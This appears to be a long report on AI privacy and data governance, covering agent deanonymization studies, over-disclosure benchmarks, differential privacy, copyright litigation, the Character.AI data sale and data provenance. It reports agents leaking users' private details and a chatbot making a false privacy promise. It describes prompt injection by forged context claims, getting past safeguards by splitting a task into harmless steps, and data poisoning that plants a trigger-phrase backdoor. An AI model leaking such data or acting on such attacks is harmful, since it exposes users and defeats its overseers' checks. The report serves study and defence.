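Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models have removed that protection. The test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, account handles and personal links. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. The cost was $1 to $4 per person.

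The team also tried the agent on real redacted text. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details, and the researchers chose the 33 who talked about their past research. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not be certain without an answer key.

For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues built a cheaper process with four steps:

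1. A language model extracts identifying details from each account's posts, such as occupation, interests and writing style.
2. A search program compares these details with those of every candidate and returns the most similar ones.
3. A second, more careful model compares the best candidates with the account.
4. A confidence score determines whether the system gives a name or stays silent.

The researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the names the process gave would be right. At that setting, it matched 45.1% of the Hacker News users to their LinkedIn pages, while an older technique without language models matched 0.1%. Linking the same person's accounts across Reddit's film communities was much harder, and the process found only 2.8% of those matches.

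People who link to their LinkedIn pages evidently don't mind being found, so a careful whistleblower would be harder to identify. Lermen and colleagues accept this but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real targets. Even if it does, every target in these experiments had a right answer to find, and real targets may not. Suppose that only one target in ten could be found, and that the agent named the wrong person for about 7.4% of all targets, as it did on Hacker News. Out of 1,000 targets, it would correctly name about 67 of the 100 who could be found, and about 74 people would be blamed for posts they didn't write.

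The agent in these tests did what its user asked, using posts people had chosen to publish. Better alignment with the user would only make it more effective. A developer can train a model to refuse, but the job can be split into ordinary tasks, such as summarising somebody's posts and searching for a person with a certain career. An earlier attack on the Anthropic interviews got past safeguards this way. Lermen and colleagues didn't split the job and, by their own count, still found 50% more matches.

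### Contextual integrity

According to the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. On this theory, using public posts can violate privacy if it breaks those norms, even though the posts are not secret. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) lists the five things that such a norm covers: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may pass.

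Suppose a woman tells her assistant about her high blood pressure while it is booking a check-up for her. A month later she asks it to fill in a job application, and it mentions the condition in a box headed "anything else we should know". The five parts are as follows:

- **Sender:** the assistant, on the applicant's behalf
- **Recipient:** an employer
- **Subject:** the applicant
- **Type of information:** a health condition
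- **Conditions:** she disclosed it so that she could get medical care

Applicants normally tell employers about their experience and qualifications, and about their health only if the job or their own request makes it relevant. The assistant has therefore violated her privacy, even though the information is true and she gave it to the assistant herself. It could have sent the same sentence to her doctor without violating her privacy, or to the employer if she had asked for a later interview because of her medication.

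Now suppose the form asks about a two-year gap in her career, when she was caring for her mother, who has dementia. She tells the assistant to explain the gap fully. The information is now about her mother, who hasn't agreed to share it and isn't the assistant's principal. An assistant that only serves its user will include the diagnosis, but one that also respects the mother's privacy might suggest "caring for a relative", which would probably satisfy the employer just as well.

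Nissenbaum's theory works best where the norms are settled. She accepts that an established norm may be bad, and that a new practice can be a reason to re-examine the norm by asking whose interests it serves and what the setting is for. With AI agents, there may be no norm yet. For example, few people have a firm view on whether an assistant may remember what a dinner guest said about a divorce. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports disagreement over whether the theory needs revising, because one agent can work in many settings at once and may change what people expect.

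### How often agents disclose too much

Researchers have turned the theory into tests by giving a model personal facts and a task that calls for only some of them. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten fictional people with an average of 147 personal details each. Models write messages for these people, such as a request to a financial adviser that should include the person's income but not their blood pressure. The main score is the share of details that a model revealed in at least one message where they did not belong, over five attempts at every task.

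GPT-5 revealed 25.1% of the details it should have withheld, GPT-4o 14.8% and the open-weight Qwen-3 32B 69.1%. GPT-4o did better partly because it shared less overall, including only 44% of the details its messages needed, compared with 57% for GPT-5. Instructions to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because the models tended to share either everything or nothing.

These are worst-case figures, and a single message is much safer. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the details after one task, but 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% once it had attempted every task five times. Small risks add up, as an agent's small errors do, so a detail with a 1% chance of appearing in any one message has an 87% chance of appearing somewhere in 200 independent messages. The test's answer key is also open to question because GPT-5 decided which details were inappropriate, though the researchers used only those on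 which it gave the same verdict when it judged from three different attitudes to privacy.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested newer models on tasks involving calendars, messages and shopping lists. In one, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies on a shopping list, and the agent also sends the personal items on it. No attacker is involved. In 67.9% of the 117 scenarios, on average, the 15 agents disclosed something they should have withheld. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included it in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%.

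The average is a poor guide to everyday use, because a search program selected scenarios in which trial agents had leaked. Comparisons between models are more informative, and Opus 4.7's result shows that an agent can be useful while leaking less. Three simple precautions also cut leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points among agents that attempted the task, and the agents did the tasks better. Almost nobody wants a colleague to see their personal shopping, so these leaks fail the user too. A system that was trying to serve its user, and was good at it, would avoid most of them.

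A secret is harder to keep when nobody has ever stated it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. In a third, a public directory shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Each fact is harmless alone, but together they reveal that the user is going to counselling, as well as where and when. When the user later asks for a packing list, the agent may mention the counselling.

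The researchers built 288 such cases into a test called MemJoin and tried it on six systems that store memories between conversations. They told the model writing the answers not to volunteer private facts that were unnecessary for the task. With a small open-weight model, the agents still revealed the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model could read every past conversation. A filter that checks each memory as the agent saves it would find nothing to remove. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) points out that an agent can also give a secret away without stating it, if the recipient already knows enough to fill in the rest.

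### Training a model to be discreet

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) treat disclosure as an alignment problem and train models directly to handle it. They generated situations in which current models leak and showed people two possible messages for each. The 599 participants marked which messages leaked something private or left out something necessary, chose the better one and explained why, producing 3,516 judgments on 1,350 pairs.

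The training resembles the usual use of human ratings, except that a language model replaces the reward model trained on those ratings. The language model reads what people wrote about two original answers to a request and compares the trained model's new answers to the same request. These comparisons supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Small open-weight agents trained this way followed human privacy norms better, both on the project's own test and on existing ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Lan (2026) substantially reduced leaks with only about 700 artificial examples, and the improvement carried over to a separate test with human labels.

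This is good evidence that alignment training can solve part of the privacy problem. However, more training to please the user can make a model less discreet. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned for helpfulness that overused its memory, for instance by bringing up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

People also disagree about what is private. In Tamber and colleagues' project, two of the raters agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked something. The raters judged on behalf of invented people, and a majority verdict may not suit a real person who is unusually private. Discretion training also doesn't help someone whose data should never have reached the agent.

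### When the context is a lie

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity to argue that no filter can stop every prompt injection without also blocking legitimate messages. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the approval is real, but the same email is an attack if the sender made the approval up. Because the email contains no hidden command, separating instructions from data isn't enough to detect the attack, and the agent has to decide whether the claim of approval is true.

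Their argument, which they call informal, has two steps. First, an attacker can lie about any of the five parts of a norm, for example by forging the sender's name or claiming a permission that nobody gave, and an agent that rejects all claims of this kind will reject the true ones too. Second, even if the agent gets all five parts right, the attacker can influence its judgment of what is legitimate by giving a reason that would justify acting quickly if it were true, such as that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave.

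In experiments, two filters designed to detect prompt injection did about as well as chance at identifying emails that falsely claimed authority. Automated attacks that manipulated the context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks. Training against prompt injection sometimes backfired. When a user had asked only for a summary and an email claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, an ordinary Llama model replied 54.0% of the time, while a version trained to resist prompt injection replied 88.2% of the time.

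The argument depends on the agent being unable to check the email's claims. An agent that can look up the refund in the department's own approval system does not need to trust the email, and the attacker would have to break into that system as well. The argument rules out a filter that can tell true claims from false ones just by reading the message. This supports the advice to limit an agent's powers, and would still do so if models learned to recognise every hidden command.

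### Limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy deals with memorisation, and it offers a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on the model's judgment. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S] + δ

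M must involve some randomness, so that the same data can lead to different models. ε (epsilon) sets how far the probabilities may differ, and a smaller ε means more privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit.

With ε = 2 and δ = 0, no result can be more than about 7.4 (e²) times as likely with a patient's record in the data as without it. An observer who starts at even odds about whether the developer used the record can therefore reach odds of at most 7.4 to 1, or about 88% confidence. An observer who starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000 can reach only about 0.7%. At ε = 8, the observer who started at even odds could in principle become 99.97% sure.

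The guarantee gets weaker with repetition. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that privacy losses add up when a company releases two models trained on the same data. If each model has ε = 2, together they have ε = 4, which raises the ceiling from 88% to 98%. Similarly, if the same fact appears in k records, the general limit for that fact is kε.

Differential privacy also does not prevent inference from general patterns. A model may learn from other patients' records that people who take a certain drug usually have a certain disease, and then correctly infer that someone taking the drug has the disease, even if that person's record was not in its training data.

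The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD):

1. Choose a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example separately, calculate the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's error on that example.
3. Shrink any gradient that exceeds a fixed size, so that one unusual record cannot have an outsized effect.
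4. Add the gradients together and add random noise, in proportion to that fixed size.
5. Adjust the weights using the noisy result.
6. Repeat, while keeping track of the total privacy loss. The amount of noise has to be large enough to keep that total within the chosen ε.

Noise does less damage when it is spread over more examples, so private training needs very large batches. Google used about 518,000 examples in each of 100,000 steps to train VaultGemma, an open-weight model with a billion parameters. When it came out in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained privately from the start. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the model has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Google tested it on roughly a million passages of its training data and found no exact or approximate memorisation, while every version of Gemma trained without differential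 privacy showed some.

VaultGemma's privacy protection considerably reduced its performance. It answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size, and 52% on a test of easy science questions, compared with 71%. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, compares its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

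VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. Sinha and McKenna write that the model essentially cannot provide a fact that appeared in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appeared in many. Some documents may have appeared in the training data up to seven times. For a fact in seven sequences, the general limit gives an ε of 14, which is too weak to guarantee much. The guarantee also doesn't cover data added later. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) confirmed this by fine-tuning VaultGemma on planted test strings.

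Training with differential privacy may also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model on Wikipedia articles about AI written after its original training, then had it write articles on the same topics. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims were correct. This fell to 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, slightly below the 32.9% it scored before fine-tuning. The differences were smaller for science articles. The privately trained models made things up rather than just leaving out what they had failed to learn. The noise added during private training seems to make a model's next-word predictions less certain, which makes wrong words more likely.

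Training for privacy reduced accuracy more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. For pretraining, Ramesh and colleagues still relied on VaultGemma a year after its release, and it did far worse than ordinary Gemma models. A hospital that used such a model to draft discharge letters would protect the privacy of former patients, but errors in the letters could harm current patients.

### Keeping less, keeping it apart and sealing it off

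Differential privacy does little for an assistant that needs its user's actual appointments. The simplest alternative is data minimisation, which *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) defines as collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. For example, the assistant filling in a job form could work from a CV alone. Software can also remove personal details before they reach a model, and in April 2026 OpenAI released a small open-weight model to do this. But the Hacker News users could still be identified after the researchers had removed their names and links, so deleting the obvious details isn't enough to make people anonymous, and removing more makes the data less useful.

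Another option is to divide an assistant's memory into separate areas, such as health and work, as Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues study in *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*. An assistant that opens only the work area cannot put a condition stored in the health area on a job form. This becomes difficult when a task needs both areas, such as arranging an interview around medical appointments. The booking code in the counselling example might also have been filed under "travel" or "calendar", where nobody would think to protect it. Deleting a memory may not be enough either, because summaries and learned habits based on it can remain, as Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*.

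Labels that stay attached to the data, like the ones CaMeL gives each value, are more flexible because a combined value can carry the restrictions of everything that went into it. Of the methods that Lahjouji and Colaco surveyed, only this kind of tracking addresses both leaks that build up over several steps and secrets that emerge over several conversations. It also covers disclosures outside the final answer, such as when an agent types a user's illness into a search engine before filling in the form. Someone still has to decide what the labels should permit, probably without being able to ask the mother with dementia.

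Secure hardware processes data in a sealed area of the chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and it can prove to a distant user which program is running there. Lin and colleagues note that this protection depends on the hardware being sound, and that the pattern of memory accesses can still reveal information. Splitting the computation between several companies' servers avoids relying on one chip, but only works if the companies don't pool what they hold. Both methods hide the data during the computation, but neither restricts what the program outputs, so an assistant running on a perfectly sealed chip could still put its user's blood pressure on a job application.

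## Data governance: who decides what a model is trained on

Secure hardware can hide a patient's letter while a model trains on it, but it cannot give the developer any right to use the letter. That right is a matter of data governance, the rules and mechanisms that decide which data people may collect, use, keep, trace and remove. For training data there are five separate questions:

- **Collection:** who may gather the data?
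- **Permission:** what did the people concerned agree to, or which law allows the use without their agreement?
- **Origin:** is there a record of where each item came from and on what terms?
- **Retention:** how long may the developer keep it?
- **Removal:** can someone have their data taken out, including from a model that has already learned from it?

A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another, for instance by keeping thorough records of books it had no permission to copy. Permission for one purpose also doesn't extend to every other purpose. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) mentions that Google offered the defunct Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data, which it wanted for training models. The employees had presumably provided that data so that they could work for the airline.

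### A wrong that comes before the model

Suppose two developers train on the same novel. One buys a copy in a country where the law allows training on bought books, and the other downloads the text from a pirate site. The rest of their training is the same, including the random numbers, so the two models have identical weights and behave identically. Only the second developer has wronged the novelist. Testing the models could not reveal this wrong, and improving their behaviour could not put it right, because it was complete before either model produced any output.

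Even if the pirated copy leads to no other lost sales and nobody ever sees a sentence of it, the novelist has lost at least the price of a book, and perhaps a licence fee. That loss comes from the copying, not from running the model, and would remain if the developer had scrapped the model the next day. People who care only about consequences can therefore accept that alignment leaves this case out. Those who think the novelist had a right to be asked have a further reason to accept it.

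The argument has limits. The developer can still make amends by paying, and the wrong may continue after training if the weights contain a copy of the book. An AI agent assembling training data for a developer could also refuse to download from a pirate site, so the alignment of an earlier system can sometimes protect the novelist from the makers of a later one.

### Training and memorisation in court

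American courts mostly ask whether training is fair use, a copyright exception that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* closely resembles the example of the two developers, since Anthropic had both bought printed books to scan and downloaded millions of pirated ones. According to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026. It required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not the models.

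In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chhabria added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the evidence in each case.

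The first American appeal court to consider whether training AI on copyrighted text is fair use ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. ROSS had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judgments. It trained the system on about 25,000 memos written by contractors, each pairing a question with several passages of varying relevance. The contractors based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, a rival service. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) upheld a finding that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, and held that the use was not fair because ROSS aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

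ROSS's product returned only passages from judgments, which have no copyright, and never displayed a headnote, so a user would have found nothing in its answers taken from Westlaw. The ruling is therefore good evidence that the law can recognise a wrong in how a system was made even when its answers are unobjectionable. It is weaker evidence that the two can be judged entirely separately, since the product's intended market was part of what made the copying unfair.

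The decision also doesn't settle the case of the novel. ROSS's system selected existing text and generated no new text, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasized that this was not a generative AI case. Copyright lawyers expect litigants to start testing how far the court's reasoning extends almost immediately.

Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised a substantial part of a book may itself be an infringing copy, perhaps even if nobody has a practical way to get the text out. A court could then order the model destroyed, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs. But because memorisation varies so much from book to book, authors will find it harder to sue as one large class.

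In November 2025, two European courts ruled within a week of each other, in apparently opposite ways, on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law because it did not store the photographs it was trained on. Getty had dropped its complaint about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, since simple prompts made the models output them, and that storing the lyrics in the weights was a reproduction. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs.

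Both were first-instance rulings and open to appeal. They conflict less than they seem to, because the London court accepted that the model in its case held no copies, while the Munich court found that the models in its case did. Cooper and colleagues' measurements suggest that both situations are common, and that a single model sometimes holds copies of some works but not others.

Alignment training can reduce one part of this liability, because a model that declines to recite lyrics will produce fewer infringing outputs. But such training would not have helped OpenAI with the Munich court's finding about storage, or Anthropic with the claims over its library.

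### European rules and the right to opt out

The EU relies more on rules that apply before anyone sues. A 2019 directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the rights holder has reserved this use. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to adopt a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training content. The Act gives the European Commission power to enforce both duties from August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

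The summary follows a template from the Commission. Providers name the large public datasets they used, state whether they licensed data or used their customers' data, and list the web domains they took the most from, generally the top 10% by amount of content. They don't have to list individual works. A novelist could learn from the summary that a provider had taken text from a certain website, but not whether that text included their novel.

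A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet the copyright duty. Those that sign it commit to:

- keeping a copyright policy
- not bypassing paywalls, and leaving out sites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent pirates
- obeying machine-readable opt-outs
- taking steps to prevent infringing outputs
- giving rights holders somewhere to complain

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Only one of the five commitments, the one about outputs, concerns what the finished model does.

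Machine-readable opt-outs are still a weak point. The code names robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website particular automated programs may fetch. Website owners designed it in 1994 to manage visits from search engines. It controls who may collect a page but not how they may use it, so an owner who wants to allow search but not training has to know the name of every training crawler. Because the file belongs to the website's owner, a novelist can't use it to protect copies of the novel on other people's sites. It also has no effect on text that a developer already holds.

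Publishers have used robots.txt heavily. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study by a group of volunteer researchers called the Data Provenance Initiative, examined 14,000 web domains behind three popular training sets. Within about a year, robots.txt restrictions came to cover more than 28% of the text from the most important and best-maintained sources in C4, one of these sets.

Several groups are working on more precise ways for websites to state how their content may be used. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in 2025 to define a vocabulary that would let a site allow search but refuse training. In December 2025, a coalition of publishers and technology companies released Really Simple Licensing, a format that also lets a site state a price. The European Commission began consulting that month on which protocols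 companies should have to recognise.

What counts as machine-readable may change as machines improve. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had used one of his pictures in compiling a dataset in 2021. The website hosting the picture had a notice in ordinary English forbidding automated downloading. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled against Kneschke, finding no proof that software in 2021 could have understood such a notice. Today's models can, so a developer who ignored the same notice now would have a much weaker defence.

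### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI ran a service on which people talked to fictional characters. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell or license substantially all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets included its users' conversations. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. A coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to block the auction of the chats.

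Some of the conversations were with "therapist" and "physician" characters and dealt with self-harm, eating disorders and thoughts of suicide. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the sale also included users' IP addresses, which can help identify them, and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged.

The contract that the company filed in November required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent. It included promises about privacy and the treatment of minors, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, points out that these lapsed when the sale closed. The states argued that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Smalley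 interviewed before the company filed the contract, expected the old policy to bind the buyer until users agreed to a new one. Users could hardly have known, when they typed their messages, whether the old policy would bind a buyer.

On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed less than three weeks earlier. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the deal as a sale of the whole platform, not a sale to a data buyer. User data will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts and data will not. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

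Better alignment could have changed one thing, which is what the chatbot told users about their privacy. According to a Justice Department filing, it assured them that "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay", but the privacy policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold. An honest chatbot would have explained this, and some users would have confided less or left. That would have mattered a good deal to those users, because people can't really consent to something they have been told won't happen.

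The chatbot could not have kept its promise, however, because it had no control over the company's database and no influence over the contract, the bidders or the judge. Better alignment might even have made the database more revealing, because people tend to tell more to a companion that listens well.

Other measures would have done more. If the company had deleted chats after a month, there would have been far fewer to sell. Saubestre suggests that customers should at least have to opt in before a buyer gets their data. Lahjouji and Colaco describe databases that store each item's purpose and consent alongside it and check them at every request. They also describe "sticky policies", which are limits on use that stay attached to data when it moves from one organisation to another. A court would still have to be willing to enforce such labels against a buyer.

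Excluding minors' accounts from the sale may also achieve less than it seems to, because the sale includes the company's models, and the company has disclosed that it trains them on users' interactions. The states asked the court to exclude both sensitive data and models trained on it. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues for pausing the sale until someone establishes how the company built the models. That should be possible, because according to the states' filings, the company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied.

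### Poisoned data

Records of origin also matter because data that are free to use may still be unsafe if someone has tampered with them. Data integrity means that the training data are what the developer believes them to be. Data poisoning is an attack on that integrity in which someone plants material that teaches a model hidden behaviour.

People used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain share of a model's training data to poison it, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of this assumption. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), each on an amount of text proportional to its size. In that text they planted documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever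 a particular phrase appeared.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so it would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents if the attack required a fixed share of the data. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Experiments with fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a smaller dataset, also suggested that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

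Producing gibberish is harmless and fairly simple. The study leaves open whether the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for pretraining attacks with subtler aims, such as inserting flaws into code. An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters and into the final dataset, which may be the hardest part. Still, 250 web pages are easy to publish, and the result removes a reason to think size alone protects a model.

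A poisoned model does something that neither its developer nor its user wants, and the cause lies in its training, so Shah and colleagues' definition at Google DeepMind would plausibly make this misalignment. But ordinary alignment tests would probably miss it, since the model behaves normally until the phrase appears. A developer who knows who supplied each document, and when it last changed, has a better chance of finding the source. (Training data can also change a model's character without any attacker, which is a matter for alignment research.)

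### Records, licences and tracing

Such records are often poor. In an earlier audit, the Data Provenance Initiative traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their original sources and compared their licences with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the entries were wrong. Such mistakes can easily happen when, for example, one group collects reviews for research only, another combines them with other data, and a third uploads the result without the restriction. A company that checks only the final upload may mistakenly believe it has permission to use the data. The Initiative published its findings with a tool that lets developers filter datasets by licence and origin.

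Some developers avoid the problem by using only text whose owners have already allowed free use. The Common Pile, which a group of universities and non-profits released in June 2025, is an eight-terabyte collection from 30 sources, including government documents, old books, research papers and code. To test whether such text was good enough to train on, the group built two models with 7 billion parameters, one trained on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing and on a good deal of unlicensed text.

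This disproves the claim that training a competent model requires unlicensed material. It doesn't show that a leading model can be trained this way, because leading models train on many times more text and Llama 2 was already two years old. Open licences are also sometimes invalid, because people upload other people's work under a licence they had no right to grant. A writer who chose an open licence in 2010 probably wasn't thinking about AI, and an author's licence doesn't give permission on behalf of the people mentioned in the document. An open licence doesn't protect against poisoning either, since anyone can attach one to a planted document.

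Records of origin tell a developer what went into a model. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in April 2025, starts from what comes out. It works for the institute's own OLMo models, whose training data are public:

1. The program takes a model's answer and finds every stretch that also appears word for word in the training data and that would no longer match if it were any longer.
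2. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches and drops common phrases.
3. It retrieves training documents that contain them.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they resemble the whole conversation.

All this takes a few seconds, even though the training data contain more than 4 trillion tokens, because the program uses an index instead of reading through them. The index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary.

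If an OLMo model reproduced a patient's discharge letter, the developer could use the tool to find the document it came from. The tool would miss a paraphrase. A match also doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, because the model might have learned the same sentence elsewhere or put it together from common patterns. Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't trace their models' answers.

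### Modules that an owner can withdraw

Tracing a document is of limited use if the developer can't then remove its influence. In ordinary training, every document can affect every weight, and the effects mix. FlexOlmo, which Ai2 and several universities introduced in July 2025, keeps them apart by giving each data owner a separate part of the model:

1. Ai2 trains a public model on data that anyone may use.
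2. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a module. The module is a second version of the model's feed-forward layers, the parts that process each token separately and hold much of what a model knows.
3. The owner trains only the new module, on the owner's own computers. The public parts stay frozen, so every owner's module learns to work alongside the same public one. The owners never share their data or coordinate their training.
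4. The owner also produces a short list of numbers, r, describing the kind of text the module handles. It starts as a summary of the owner's documents and improves during training.
5. Somebody combines the modules into one model. A router decides how much each one contributes to each token.

If x is the model's internal representation of a token and Mᵢ(x) is what module i makes of it, the combined layer computes

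output = w₁M₁(x) + w₂M₂(x) + … + wₙMₙ(x)

The weight wᵢ increases with how well rᵢ matches x, and the weights add up to one. In practice, the router uses only the few best-matching modules to save computation. An owner can withdraw by having the operator delete Mᵢ and rᵢ. The router then divides the work among the remaining modules, with no retraining needed.

The developers tested models of up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. They used public data and seven specialised collections, such as news, fiction and academic papers, which stood in for private data. Adding the specialised modules improved on the public model by 41% on average, and the combined model did 10.1% better than models built with earlier ways of combining separately trained models. It also beat a conventional model with the same kind of architecture, trained on all the data without restriction and with the same amount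 of computing. Separate training therefore reduced performance little or not at all, at least at this scale.

Withdrawing a module removes all of its influence on the model, because no other part of the model learned from the owner's data. But the operator has to actually delete the module, and the owner can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. A module may also have memorised text, so sharing it can reveal some of the data it was supposed to keep private. Owners can reduce this risk by training it with differential privacy, though this usually lowers the module's quality. Without retraining, data can only be removed a whole module at a time. If a publisher contributed 10,000 novels, it would have to retrain its module to remove one novelist's work.

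### Unlearning

Most existing models have no such modules, and their developers can only try to remove data afterwards. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training. Let A be the training procedure, D the full dataset and F the part to forget. An unlearning procedure U is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

P[U(A(D), D, F) in S] = P[A(D without F) in S]

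The left side of the formula describes the model that was trained on everything and then went through unlearning, and the right side describes a model trained from the start without F. The formula compares probabilities because even two retrainings without F would give slightly different weights. If the probabilities are equal, someone who inspected every weight could not tell whether the developer had unlearned the novel or never used it.

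Even with exact unlearning, the retrained model would still learn the novel's plot from reviews and some of its famous lines from quotations. This may satisfy a novelist who objects to the copying, but a patient whose diagnosis appears in five documents needs the developer to find all five.

The obvious way to remove data exactly is to retrain the model without it, which means repeating all of training for each request. In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate small model on each, and combines their outputs by majority vote. When someone asks for their record to be removed, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, starting from a copy saved before that record was used. With 20 parts of equal size, this takes at most about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. But each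 small model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious disadvantage for a language model.

A weaker standard lets the two sides differ slightly, within limits set by ε and δ, as in differential privacy. Some methods provably meet this standard for simple models, but the proofs rely on mathematical properties that large neural networks lack.

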